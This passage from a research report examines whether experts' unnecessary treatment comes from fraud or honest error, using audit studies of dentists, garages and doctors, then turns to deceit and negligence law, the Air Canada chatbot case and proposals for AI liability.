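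Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer write in their survey that any recommendation of treatment in this study counts as unnecessary "and hence as fraudulent". But an unnecessary recommendation isn't always fraudulent, because a dentist may sincerely have thought that the decay needed a filling.

Still, several results suggest a financial motive. Dentists who recommended fillings had an average wait of 6.2 working days for an appointment, compared with 9.8 for the others. Dentists with empty slots had more to gain from extra work. Those who displayed their price level in the practice, as the law requires, were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists who follow the display rule may also be more inclined to follow treatment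 guidelines.

Honest misdiagnosis could also explain both results. A dentist with poor judgement may have empty slots because patients avoid her. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that patients can tell which dentists have poor judgement, but they had too few online ratings to check. And a dentist who doesn't know the rule about displaying prices may not know the treatment guidelines either.

The patient's clothes also affected the recommendations. When he dressed as a student, 38% of dentists recommended fillings, compared with 20% when he wore a suit and an expensive watch. His teeth were the same, so diagnostic error alone cannot explain the gap. But a dentist who wanted to make money would presumably have targeted the patient with the watch. One of the cooperating dentists suggested that colleagues might treat a poorer patient as a precaution, expecting him to skip later check-ups. The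 patient had brought a recent X-ray, though, which suggests that he took care of his teeth.

The main evidence for honest disagreement is how much the recommendations varied. Individual dentists proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. If they had all exaggerated the same patch of decay, they would probably have named the same one or two teeth. A dentist who invents the need for a filling also has good reason to choose a tooth with a visible mark, in case somebody checks. The variation suggests that at least some dentists saw different things in the same mouth.

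This evidence is limited because three dentists who each proposed several fillings could account for all 13 teeth, while the other 47 agreed with one another. The patient also had two smaller patches of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling, which dentists could have misread honestly or used as a pretext for fillings.

The four cooperating dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error, but their agreement does not show that other dentists would see it the same way. If 28% of all dentists sincerely favoured a filling, four dentists chosen at random would all advise against it about 27% of the time (0.72⁴). The researchers had also looked for a patient on whom the four would agree.

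A dishonest dentist might have become more cautious after hearing about the website, but one who believed in her recommendation had no reason to change it. The rate for both outfits combined barely changed, at 29% without mention of the website and 27% with it. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that diagnostic error could explain why the difference was so small, and that they cannot rule it out as a partial cause of their other results. The 28% is therefore best read as a rate of overtreatment, an unknown part of which was fraud.

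### When weak skills and strong motives go together

Rasch and Waibel tried to account for differences in competence directly. They used tests in which the German automobile club ADAC sent cars with five planted faults to garages for an inspection. The faults included a loose exhaust, low coolant and an underinflated spare wheel, and all five were on the manufacturers' inspection lists. Rasch and Waibel measured a garage's competence by the number of faults it found.

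Six of the 134 garages in Rasch and Waibel's main analysis charged for repairs they had not done. These six found an average of 3.0 faults, compared with 4.3 for the others. Three of the six had debts that exceeded their assets, compared with 12% of the other garages. Holding other factors constant, Rasch and Waibel estimated that garages whose debts exceeded their assets were about 11 percentage points more likely to overcharge, and that each additional fault found lowered the probability by about 4 points.

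Rasch and Waibel use costs to explain why more competent garages exaggerate the needed repairs less. In their model, a client who is told he needs an expensive repair may leave for a second opinion. A competent garage loses more profit when he leaves because it can do the work more cheaply.

The link may also come partly from how ADAC measured overcharging, which it recorded when a garage billed for more repairs than the number of faults it had fixed. A mechanic who fixed all five faults had none left to bill for falsely, but one who ticked off the whole inspection list without looking could overcharge for any fault she missed. None of the six garages that overcharged had found all five. The number of faults found also reflects effort as well as skill, since checking the air in a spare wheel takes little skill. Rasch and Waibel could not distinguish deliberate overcharging from billing mistakes,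 and with only six cases, one or two mistakes could have changed the results considerably.

Skill and motive are also hard to separate because each can affect the other. A garage that often misses faults may lose clients and run into debt, which gives it a stronger reason to cheat. Weaker garages in the ADAC data were somewhat more likely to be in financial trouble. Conversely, a garage that makes its money by selling batteries has little reason to get good at finding loose cables. Controlling for how many of the five faults a garage found removes only the part of skill that those faults measure.

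Even an experiment that assigns motives at random cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose a technician cannot work out why a computer will not start. If the client is paying, she may keep looking or give up, but if an insurer is paying, she may replace one part after another until the computer works. The bill rises with insurance, as it would if she were cheating, although she believes each new part might help. A more skilled technician would have found the fault and charged both clients the same. To tell the first technician from a cheat, researchers would also need to know what she can diagnose when she is not selling the repair.

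## Separating what doctors know from what they do

Health researchers can find out what a doctor can diagnose when she has nothing to sell. They send an actor with rehearsed symptoms to a doctor who doesn't know she is being tested, and record what she asks him and what she gives him. Later they interview her about the same case, with the interviewer playing the client. The know-do gap is the difference between what she shows she knows in the interview and what she did for the actor.

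A doctor who gets the case wrong both in the interview and with the actor probably doesn't know better. If she gets it right in the interview but wrong with the actor, she had the knowledge but did not use it. She may have been in a hurry, earned more from another drug, run out of the right one, or given the client what she thought he wanted. The gap between her interview and her practice does not show which, so researchers need further comparisons to tell carelessness from fraud. The interview is also an imperfect test. A doctor may recite a textbook rule that she privately doubts, which overstates the gap, or put little effort into the interview, which understates it.

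### The same doctors in two practices

Das, Holla and colleagues (2016), in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, compared public and private care in Madhya Pradesh, a poor state in central India. Actors made over 1,100 visits, each time describing one of three cases: chest pain from unstable angina (a warning of a possible heart attack), asthma, or dysentery in a small child who had stayed at home. Each opening complaint fitted several illnesses, but the right questions led to a clear diagnosis. Doctors rarely spot such actors. In a pilot in Delhi, Das and colleagues told doctors to expect an actor within six months, and the doctors correctly identified the actor in only two of 248 visits.

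Public clinics in the study paid fixed salaries and charged clients little or nothing. Private clinics charged for each visit, and most also sold medicines. The figures below come from a working-paper version, *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2015). The last two columns cover qualified public doctors who also had a private practice.

| | Public clinics | Private clinics | Same doctors in public practice | Same doctors in private practice |
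|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes with the client | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | about 3 |
| Essential questions and examinations completed | 16% | 23% | 18% | about 27% |
| Clients given a correct treatment | about a quarter | no significant difference | 38% | 52% |

The first two columns compare people with different skills as well as different incentives. Most private providers had no formal medical training. Public clinics were not reliably better staffed, because only 26% of their providers had a medical degree and support staff often filled in for absent doctors. Private providers worked harder but did not give the correct treatment significantly more often, and lack of knowledge is a likely reason. They asked more of the easy questions than public providers did, but no more of the questions that best distinguish good providers from weak ones.

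The last two columns compare the same 70 doctors in public and private practice, which holds skill constant. Actors visited each doctor in both places. In private practice, the doctors spent twice as long with the client, asked more of both the easy and the informative questions, and gave a correct treatment 14 percentage points more often. Better equipment and shorter queues did not explain the difference. In public practice, these doctors failed to treat 62% of clients correctly, so low effort accounts for at least 14 of those 62 points. It may account for more, since even the private visits lasted only three minutes.

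A doctor may also make little effort on purpose. If she wants clients to move to her paid practice, she has a reason to hurry them in her free one, and comparing her work in the two practices cannot show whether she hurries them for this reason or out of indifference.

Public providers gave unnecessary treatment in about seven in ten visits, and the rate among private providers was not significantly different. Doctors who worked in both sectors gave it about equally often in each, and if anything prescribed antibiotics less often in their private practice. This is surprising if profit is the main cause, because private fees rose with the number of medicines dispensed.

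In Das and colleagues' model, the precision of a doctor's new information equals her effort multiplied by her knowledge. She prescribes enough medicines to cover the illnesses she still thinks possible. The profit on each medicine tempts her to prescribe more. But payment for her effort makes her look more carefully, and when she is surer of the diagnosis, she has less need to cover the alternatives. In a clinic where doctors make little effort, the extra care can reduce prescribing by more than the profit increases it. Some overtreatment is therefore an honest substitute for a diagnosis. Multiplying effort by knowledge also fits the results for untrained private providers, who learned less from extra questions than a doctor would have.

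### What qualified doctors knew

*The "Know-Do" gap in primary medical care* (Das and Mohpal, 2016) matched visits in Madhya Pradesh with interviews of the same providers. The table shows the 366 cases involving qualified doctors. "Overtreated" means that the doctor gave the correct treatment plus something unnecessary.

| In the interview | Treated the actor correctly | Overtreated the actor | Treated the actor wrongly | Total |
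|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment | 25 | 46 | 44 | 115 |
| Overtreatment | 42 | 114 | 81 | 237 |
| Wrong treatment | 1 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 68 | 168 | 130 | 366 |

A doctor who knowingly sells unnecessary medicine would be expected to name the correct treatment in the interview but overtreat the actor. Only 46 of the 168 cases of overtreatment (27%) fit this pattern. Das and Mohpal list these cases both as possible manipulation and as cases in which the doctor should have done better, because haste could also produce this pattern. They found little difference in this pattern between public and private doctors, although private doctors had more to gain from selling medicines.

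In 114 of the 168 cases, the doctor also recommended unnecessary treatment in the interview, where there was nothing to sell. Most of these doctors probably believed the extra medicines were useful. But a habit that began as a way to make money could carry over into an interview, so the 27% is not a firm upper limit on fraud.

In 125 of the 130 cases of wrong treatment, the doctor had named the correct treatment in the interview, with or without extras. Qualified doctors in this sample therefore seem to have given the wrong treatment mostly because they did not use what they knew, whereas their overtreatment seems to have come mostly from what they believed.

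### Unneeded antibiotics in China

Xue, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Ability and Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions*, added a step to separate knowing how to diagnose a condition from knowing how to treat it. Actors visited village clinics and township health centres in three Chinese provinces and described symptoms of tuberculosis, viral gastroenteritis or unstable angina. None of them should have received antibiotics at that visit. Two to three weeks later, interviewers took the same doctors through the same case. If a doctor reached the wrong diagnosis, the interviewers told her the right one and asked again how she would treat it.

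| Situation | Doctors who prescribed antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Visit by an actor | 42% |
| Interview, doctor makes the diagnosis | 30% |
| Interview, doctor knows the correct diagnosis | 10% |

The first drop, of 12 points, is the know-do gap, which covers everything that keeps doctors from acting on their knowledge, including profit from drug sales, missing equipment and what they think clients want. The second drop, of 20 points, measures how often doctors prescribed antibiotics because they could not work out what was wrong. The remaining 10 points come from doctors who thought antibiotics were right even for the correct diagnosis. Poor diagnosis therefore accounts for nearly half of the unneeded prescriptions, and the know-do gap for 29%.

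Other results also suggest that knowing the diagnosis affects what doctors prescribe. Doctors diagnosed the illness correctly in only 34% of interviews, and those who did were much less likely to prescribe antibiotics. Broad-spectrum drugs, which act against many kinds of bacteria, made up 91% of antibiotic prescriptions when doctors did not know the diagnosis and 53% when they did. Like the Indian doctors in the model, they seem to have used medicine to cover several possible illnesses.

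But better training might not produce the second drop in real consultations, because the doctors learned the diagnosis in an interview, with no drug to sell and no client waiting. In a real consultation, a doctor who profits from antibiotics might prescribe them however sure she is of the diagnosis. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how resolving the uncertainty changes real prescribing, but they cite an Indian study in which pharmacists were much less likely to give antibiotics to actors who brought a laboratory report confirming tuberculosis. *Role of diagnostic testing in reducing unnecessary antibiotic use* similarly found that clinics in China's Shaanxi province prescribed fewer antibiotics for colds and sore throats if they had a blood test for inflammation. That is only a correlation, and clinics that buy such a test may be more careful in other ways.

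An earlier Chinese experiment suggested a profit motive instead. In *Addressing Antibiotic Abuse in China*, Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) had healthy young actors complain of mild, cold-like symptoms. Some told the doctor that they would buy any drugs elsewhere, so the doctor would not profit from prescribing them. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to these actors much less often, and Currie and colleagues concluded that financial incentives were the main cause of overuse, at least for young clients with mild symptoms.

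The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A mild cold leaves little diagnostic doubt, so profit can have more influence on what a doctor prescribes. Tuberculosis is harder to recognise, and actors with its symptoms received unneeded antibiotics in 64% of visits, compared with 11% for angina, where the chest pain does not suggest an infection. Profit and doubt may also combine, since a doctor who is unsure has an excuse to choose the more profitable drug.

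### What Indian providers think parents want

Oral rehydration salts are a cheap powder that prevents most deaths from childhood diarrhoea when given in water. Most providers in developing countries know this, yet few prescribe it. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) tested three explanations with more than 2,000 providers in 253 towns in the Indian states of Karnataka and Bihar. Actors described a two-year-old with diarrhoea. Some asked for the salts, some asked for antibiotics and others expressed no preference. Some of those with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere. In half of the towns, providers received a six-week supply of the salts.

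| What the researchers changed | Effect on providers who gave or prescribed the salts | Share of underprescribing explained |
|---|---|---|
| The client asked for the salts | Up from 28% to 55% | 42% |
| The provider had a supply | Up 7 points | 6% |
| The provider could not profit from the sale | No effect on average, up 9 points at pharmacies | 5% |

The last column combines each effect with survey estimates of how common the problem is. Providers thought only 18% of their clients wanted the salts, although households named them more often than any other treatment.

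The gap between beliefs and profit is probably smaller than 42% against 5%. When a client buys elsewhere, the provider makes no profit on that sale but still wants him to come back. If she gives parents a "strong" medicine to keep their custom, she also has a financial motive. A client who asks for the salts also reminds a careless provider of the right treatment, so part of the 27-point rise may come from the reminder. Together, the three explanations account for only a little over half of the underprescribing.

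Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing*, studied the opposite error, unneeded antibiotics for the same complaint. Seventy percent of providers prescribed them without any sign of a bacterial infection, including 62% of those who knew they were inappropriate. The researchers estimate that prescribing would fall by 30 percentage points if providers acted on what they knew, but by only 6 if they had perfect knowledge. They conclude that lack of knowledge explains little of the overprescribing.

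That conclusion depends on the order of the two steps. Teaching the other providers what the first group knows would help little, because the first group mostly prescribes antibiotics anyway. But if all providers acted on what they already know, about 40% would still prescribe antibiotics, all because they did not know better. Xue and colleagues started by assuming that providers act on what they know, so the two countries' figures are comparable only if the Indian ones were calculated in the same order.

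| | Rural China | Private providers in two Indian states |
|---|---|---|
| Gave unneeded antibiotics to actors | 42% | 70% |
| Would do so if they acted on what they know | 30% | about 40% |
| Share of the problem due to the know-do gap | 29% | about 43% |
| Share due to lack of knowledge | 71% | about 57% |

By this measure the know-do gap matters more in the Indian study, but lack of knowledge is the larger cause in both. The remaining difference may reflect the cases and the providers as much as the countries. The Chinese average includes tuberculosis, which is hard to diagnose, while the actors in the Indian study all described diarrhoea. Only 20% of the Indian providers were qualified doctors in conventional medicine, according to The Tribune, and 22% were pharmacies. Duke University reports that the know-do gap was widest at pharmacies and among providers with less formal training.

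Providers' beliefs about clients again explained much of the gap. When actors asked for the salts, antibiotic prescribing fell by 17 percentage points, while removing the profit or supplying the salts had no meaningful effect. Yet the 1,189 parents and other carers surveyed did not prefer providers who give antibiotics.

This behaviour is hard to classify as fraud or honest error. The provider knows that antibiotics will not help but is sincerely wrong about what the parent wants. If she lets the parent believe that the child needs them, she is knowingly recommending unnecessary treatment, which is fraud by the definition used here even if she earns nothing extra. If she says that they probably won't help and the parent takes them anyway, she has not deceived anyone. The actors' visits show what providers prescribed, but not how honestly they explained it.

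### Errors in both directions

Researchers can sometimes learn about doctors' motives without interviewing them, by checking whether their mistakes go in one direction or both. Suppose an emergency doctor should test patients for a heart attack if their risk is above 5%. If she earns money from each test, she may also test people whose risk is 3% or 4%, but she has no financial reason to send home someone with a 20% risk untested. A doctor who judges risk badly will make both kinds of mistake.

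In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm to predict the risk of a heart attack from medical records and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors can see things that the records leave out, so a disagreement does not prove that the doctor was wrong. They therefore checked what happened to the patients. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who gained nothing from it, and left many at predictably high risk untested, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die. Doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

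Incentives alone cannot easily explain both errors, and this affects the remedy. If a hospital cuts the fee for each test, a doctor who was testing for money will first stop testing clients with a 3% risk, but a doctor who misjudges risk may also stop testing some with a 20% risk.

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) makes a similar comparison between American radiologists, who were assigned chest X-rays more or less at random and so had similar mixes of patients. If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, or in how much they gained from a diagnosis, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients have pneumonia. One radiologist diagnoses 10 people and finds 8 of the cases, while another diagnoses 16 and finds only 6. The second cannot simply be more cautious, because she misses more cases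 as well as raising more false alarms. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often did tend to miss more cases, and they attributed 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions to skill.

Errors in both directions can come from carelessness as well as lack of skill, because a radiologist who hardly looks at the X-ray will make them too. Errors in one direction do not prove a profit motive. *Primary Care Providers Over-Treat Patients Based on Overestimation of Medical Conditions* (Kotz, 2021) describes research in which practitioners often overestimated the chance that a client was ill, given the symptoms and test results. Someone who makes this mistake will overtreat clients in good faith. A doctor who knows that her judgement is weak may also deliberately favour treatment, like the unskilled mechanic who fits a radiator in every car.

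The test also fails when the overtreatment and undertreatment involve different services. A provider who sells a child antibiotics instead of rehydration salts overtreats with the first and undertreats by withholding the second, and profit could explain both errors. Researchers have to count both kinds of error for the same decision, such as whether to test for a heart attack.

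## Negligence law: liability without dishonesty

Researchers need hundreds of visits and interviews to tell careless doctors from dishonest ones, and even then they cannot say which doctor lied to which client. A client who sues over one bad recommendation has far less evidence. He has to prove what the expert believed if he sues for fraud, but for negligence he only has to prove that she fell below the standard of care, which is the level of care and skill the law requires regardless of her intent.

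### What counts as deceit

The leading English case on fraud is *Derry v Peek* (1889). In 1883 the directors of a Plymouth tramway company published a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power. In fact the company needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the Board refused for most of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit. The House of Lords ruled for the directors because they had honestly believed the statement.

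A false statement is deceit if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. An honest belief is a complete defence even if unreasonable, although its unreasonableness may be evidence that the speaker did not hold it. The directors' lawyers distinguished not caring whether a statement is true, which is fraud, from making an untrue statement through lack of care, which is not.

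A mechanic who glances at a wet radiator and sincerely concludes that it is broken has not committed deceit, but it is deceit to name a part without caring whether it is the right one.

One of the judges, Lord Bramwell, hoped that company promoters would not take the ruling as a licence to be inaccurate, since the public was at the mercy of people "sometimes dishonest, sometimes over sanguine". The tort of deceit protects the public only from the dishonest ones.

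English law first gave clients a general claim for careless advice in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963. An advertising agency had asked a bank about a customer's finances and lost money by relying on the favourable reply. Britain's highest court held that someone who takes responsibility for advice must give it carefully, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility for its reply.

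### The four elements

To win a negligence claim, a client has to establish four things:

- Duty: the expert owed him care. Doctors, lawyers and mechanics owe it to their own clients, but not to everyone who hears their advice. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), careless auditors owed no duty to a company that relied on their figures for a takeover bid.
- Breach: she fell below the standard of care.
- Causation: he would probably have avoided the harm if she had met the standard.
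- Loss: he suffered harm for which the law awards damages.

Even obvious carelessness does not make an expert liable if it did not cause the harm. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor did not come when nurses called her to a two-year-old with breathing trouble, who then had a cardiac arrest. She admitted that staying away was negligent, but said that she would not have put a breathing tube into the child's windpipe even if she had come. The courts accepted that this would have been a proper decision, so in law her absence did not cause the harm.

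The four causes of wrong advice from the start of this report fare differently under the two kinds of claim.

| Cause of the wrong advice | Deceit | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | Usually also a breach |
| Carelessness | Only if she did not believe her advice or did not care whether it was true | Yes, if she fell below the standard |
| Lack of skill | No | Yes, if she fell below the standard |
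| Bad luck | No | No |

Negligence law does not excuse an unskilled expert because she did her best. It holds her to the standard of a competent practitioner, which gives her a reason to train or to refer difficult cases to someone else.

### How much care is enough

The best-known formula comes from Judge Learned Hand in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours when it broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Under Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L. The harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges about, so the court held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

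The same comparison works for the garage, where a perfect diagnosis costs 10 and four clients in ten need a radiator. A gasket that fails causes a loss of 110, because the client goes without a working car worth 150 but saves the extra 40 a radiator would have cost. An unnecessary radiator wastes 40. In the last row of the table, the diagnosis is instead right nine times in ten, and a second test costing another 10 would catch the remaining errors.

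| What the mechanic leaves out | B | P × L | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis, before fitting a gasket | 10 | 0.4 × 110 = 44 | Yes |
| The diagnosis, before fitting a radiator | 10 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | Yes |
| The second test | 10 | 0.04 × 110 + 0.06 × 40 = 6.8 | No |

A mechanic who fits radiators without looking never incurs a failure penalty, but is liable under the Hand formula. The formula also shows why a careful expert who is wrong is not liable. A mechanic who skips the second test gives ten in every hundred clients the wrong repair, and none of them can recover damages, because the test would have cost more than the losses it prevented.

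In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, two consultants thought that a patient probably had tuberculosis but might have Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They took a biopsy instead of waiting for the tuberculosis test result, and the operation paralysed one of her vocal cords. She turned out to have tuberculosis, but she lost her case because other specialists considered the decision reasonable given what the consultants knew at the time.

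### Professional custom and its limits

Judges rarely have figures for P and L and do not know how to diagnose Hodgkin's disease, so they have mostly relied on what the profession does. Under the English test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. Mr Bolam was injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave him without a muscle relaxant or physical restraint. He lost because doctors disagreed about whether to use either precaution.

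A whole profession can be careless. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the judges kept the power to reject professional opinion, though they expected to use it rarely. According to the passage quoted in isurv's note on the case, a doctor can be liable despite supporting opinion if that opinion is not "reasonable or responsible". *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) went further on what patients must be told before they agree to treatment. An obstetrician had not told a small, diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks, whatever other doctors usually tell them. The *Bolam* test still applies to the diagnosis itself.

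American law traditionally gave doctors even more freedom. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, quotes a Wisconsin decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". That is changing. Members of the American Law Institute approved a new Restatement of medical malpractice law on 17 May 2024, according to the Institute's *Torts* (2024). Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. Section 5 requires the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers", as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives' *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* explains that custom remains evidence of competent care, but juries can sometimes find that it falls short.

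Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly supports the change, thinks it is less radical than it looks. Nearly half the states had already abandoned the custom-based standard, and many others ignored it in practice, partly because expert witnesses seldom know what most doctors do. He also sees reasons to distrust custom. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of tight blood-sugar control, only one diabetic in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. A custom-based standard also makes it risky for a doctor to adopt a better treatment before her colleagues do.

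The know-do gap is another reason not to apply custom strictly. In the Indian antibiotics study described earlier, 70% of providers prescribed unneeded antibiotics, including most of those who knew the drugs were not needed. A court that applied custom strictly would have to call this proper care. Under section 5, it could ask what these providers regard as competent, and many would say their own prescriptions fell short.

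### How large damages would have to be

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, work out when damages lead an expert both to look for the problem and to act honestly on what she finds. In their model, she can owe damages for overtreatment or undertreatment, but clients can prove either error only some of the time.

Suppose clients can prove 80% of failed gaskets but only 10% of unnecessary radiators. The garage charges 44 for a gasket and 84 for a radiator, a margin of 24 on each. It owes 75 for a proven failed gasket and 400 for a proven unnecessary radiator.

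| What the mechanic does | Margin | Expected damages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits gaskets without a diagnosis | 24 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 75 = 24 | 0 |
| Fits radiators without a diagnosis | 24 | 0.6 × 0.1 × 400 = 24 | 0 |
| Diagnoses, then fits what the car needs | 24 | 0 | 24 minus the cost of the diagnosis |

She will diagnose whenever it costs less than 24, which is also what a diagnosis saves compared with fitting a radiator in every car, the best plan without a diagnosis. The margins only have to be close enough that the expected damages outweigh what she would gain by knowingly selling the wrong repair.

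An unnecessary radiator wastes 40, but only one case in ten comes to light, so the damages are ten times as much, or 400. If only one case in a hundred came to light, the damages would have to be 4,000. Chen and colleagues accept that the best damages are sometimes punitive.

Damages that only compensate clients would work badly here. If margins were equal and damages were 110 and 40, guessing "gasket" would cost the mechanic about 35 per client and guessing "radiator" only 2.4. So she would fit a radiator in every car rather than pay 10 for a diagnosis.

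Overtreatment can sometimes be proved. Comparing many clients can reveal a pattern that no single client could have noticed. Chen and colleagues mention that the hospital group Dignity Health paid $37 million in a case over medically unnecessary admissions, and that one hospital gave double CT scans of the chest at nearly ten times the national average.

### How price competition weakens liability

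In this model, the expert sometimes recognises the problem at once. Suppose mechanics do so in eight cases out of ten, and that in the other two a diagnosis costs between 0 and 40. At prices of 44 and 84, clients pay the full margin even on the easy cases. A rival can attract them by selling gaskets at cost, for 20. The rival then earns an average of 9.6 on a correct repair, so she skips any diagnosis that costs more than that and fits a radiator.

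The client does not mind, because the damages he expects for unnecessary radiators compensate him for the missing diagnosis. The table compares free competition with two remedies that Chen and colleagues propose. The damages stay at 75 and 400 throughout.

| Rule | Price of a gasket | Price of a radiator | She diagnoses unclear cases if it costs less than | Client's average gain | Total surplus |
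|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum prices | 44 | 84 | 24 | 90 | 110.6 |
| Free competition | 20 | 84 | 9.6 | 102.2 | 110.1 |
| Competition with a duty to serve | 23.4 | 63.4 | 24 | 110.6 | 110.6 |

Changing the level of damages would not secure every worthwhile diagnosis under free competition in this example. But the loss is small because few cases are unclear, and clients are better off than they would be with minimum prices.

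Under a duty to serve, the expert may not send a client away once she has seen his problem. Competition can then lower prices without making her refuse the hard cases, on which she loses money. Chen and colleagues admit that this duty is difficult to enforce outside emergencies, since a dentist can always refer a client to a specialist. Setting minimum prices requires a regulator who knows the expert's costs.

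The model also differs from negligence law in that the expert pays whenever a client proves that the treatment was wrong, however careful she was. This is harmless in the model because a diagnosis never fails, so a wrong treatment proves that she did not do one. A real doctor with an imperfect test would have to pay even when the error was bad luck, and could reduce what she pays by favouring whichever error is harder to prove. Negligence law does not hold a careful doctor liable, but only if the court can tell that she was careful.

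### What malpractice claims achieve

Very few clients injured by negligence sue. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) matched about 30,000 hospital records from New York State in 1984 with malpractice claims. Reviewers found 280 clients whom negligent care had injured, eight of whom had filed a claim. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, Localio and colleagues estimated that about 1.5% of such clients filed claims. At that rate, even if every claim succeeded, damages would have to be about 65 times the loss for a negligent doctor to expect to bear the full cost of her errors. Most of the claims in the study came from clients whose records showed no negligent injury.

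The system does better once a client has filed a claim. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Claimants received money in 73% of cases where an error had caused an injury, and in 28% of cases where the reviewers found an injury but no error. Payments were also larger when the reviewers found an error. But for every dollar that reached claimants, the system spent another 54 cents on lawyers, experts and administration. The reviewers worked from the insurers' files and knew that the client had come to harm, which may have led them to judge some reasonable decisions as mistakes.

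Judging by the two studies together, the main weakness of negligence law is that many clients harmed by negligence never sue. Many never learn that something went wrong, or they put it down to their illness. Others know but have losses too small to interest a lawyer. The first problem is especially severe in expert services, because clients cannot sue over errors they are unable to detect.

Doctors respond to negligence law. Frakes found in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013) that when American states began judging doctors by national practice instead of local custom, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30% to 50%. Patients' health did not measurably change.

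Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to order tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves, a practice called defensive medicine. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber measured it in the US military, where active-duty service members could not sue over care they received in military hospitals. Their families could sue, and so could service members treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber found evidence, which they call suggestive, that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that some of the extra care doctors provide under threat of a lawsuit is overtreatment, although the doctors may believe it is needed.

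*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review in *JAMA* by Mello and colleagues, covered 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of being sued. These studies mostly compare stronger with weaker liability, so they cannot show what would happen if doctors faced no liability. They give little reason to expect that more lawsuits of the present kind would improve diagnosis.

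### A chatbot's mistake

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days, and then learned that the airline did not allow applications after travel.

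In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian counterpart of *Hedley Byrne*. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was wrong, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

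In an email, Hedley (2024) described *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* as a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The tribunal had no evidence of how the chatbot worked or how the airline had tested it, and inferred carelessness largely from the chatbot's wrong answer. A company that showed it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have done better.

The facts were also unusually favourable to the client. Moffatt had a screenshot, the airline's staff confirmed the mistake, and the loss was the difference between two fares. Someone who settles a lawsuit for too little on a chatbot's advice may never discover that the advice was wrong.

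### Developers, deployers and professional users

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards such as reasonable care. A rule that depends on intention might let companies escape liability by using AI systems, which Ayres and Balkin believe have no intentions. The law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind to protect human freedom, for example so that people do not censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin see no such freedom to protect in an AI program. They therefore argue that the people and companies behind it should be liable if they fail to take reasonable steps to reduce its risks, and that nobody should owe less care because a program has replaced a human agent.

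*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should, for a specific purpose, treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. The section on trained AI systems covers the separate question of whether AI systems really have intentions.

Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, each party's duty depends on its part in producing the advice:

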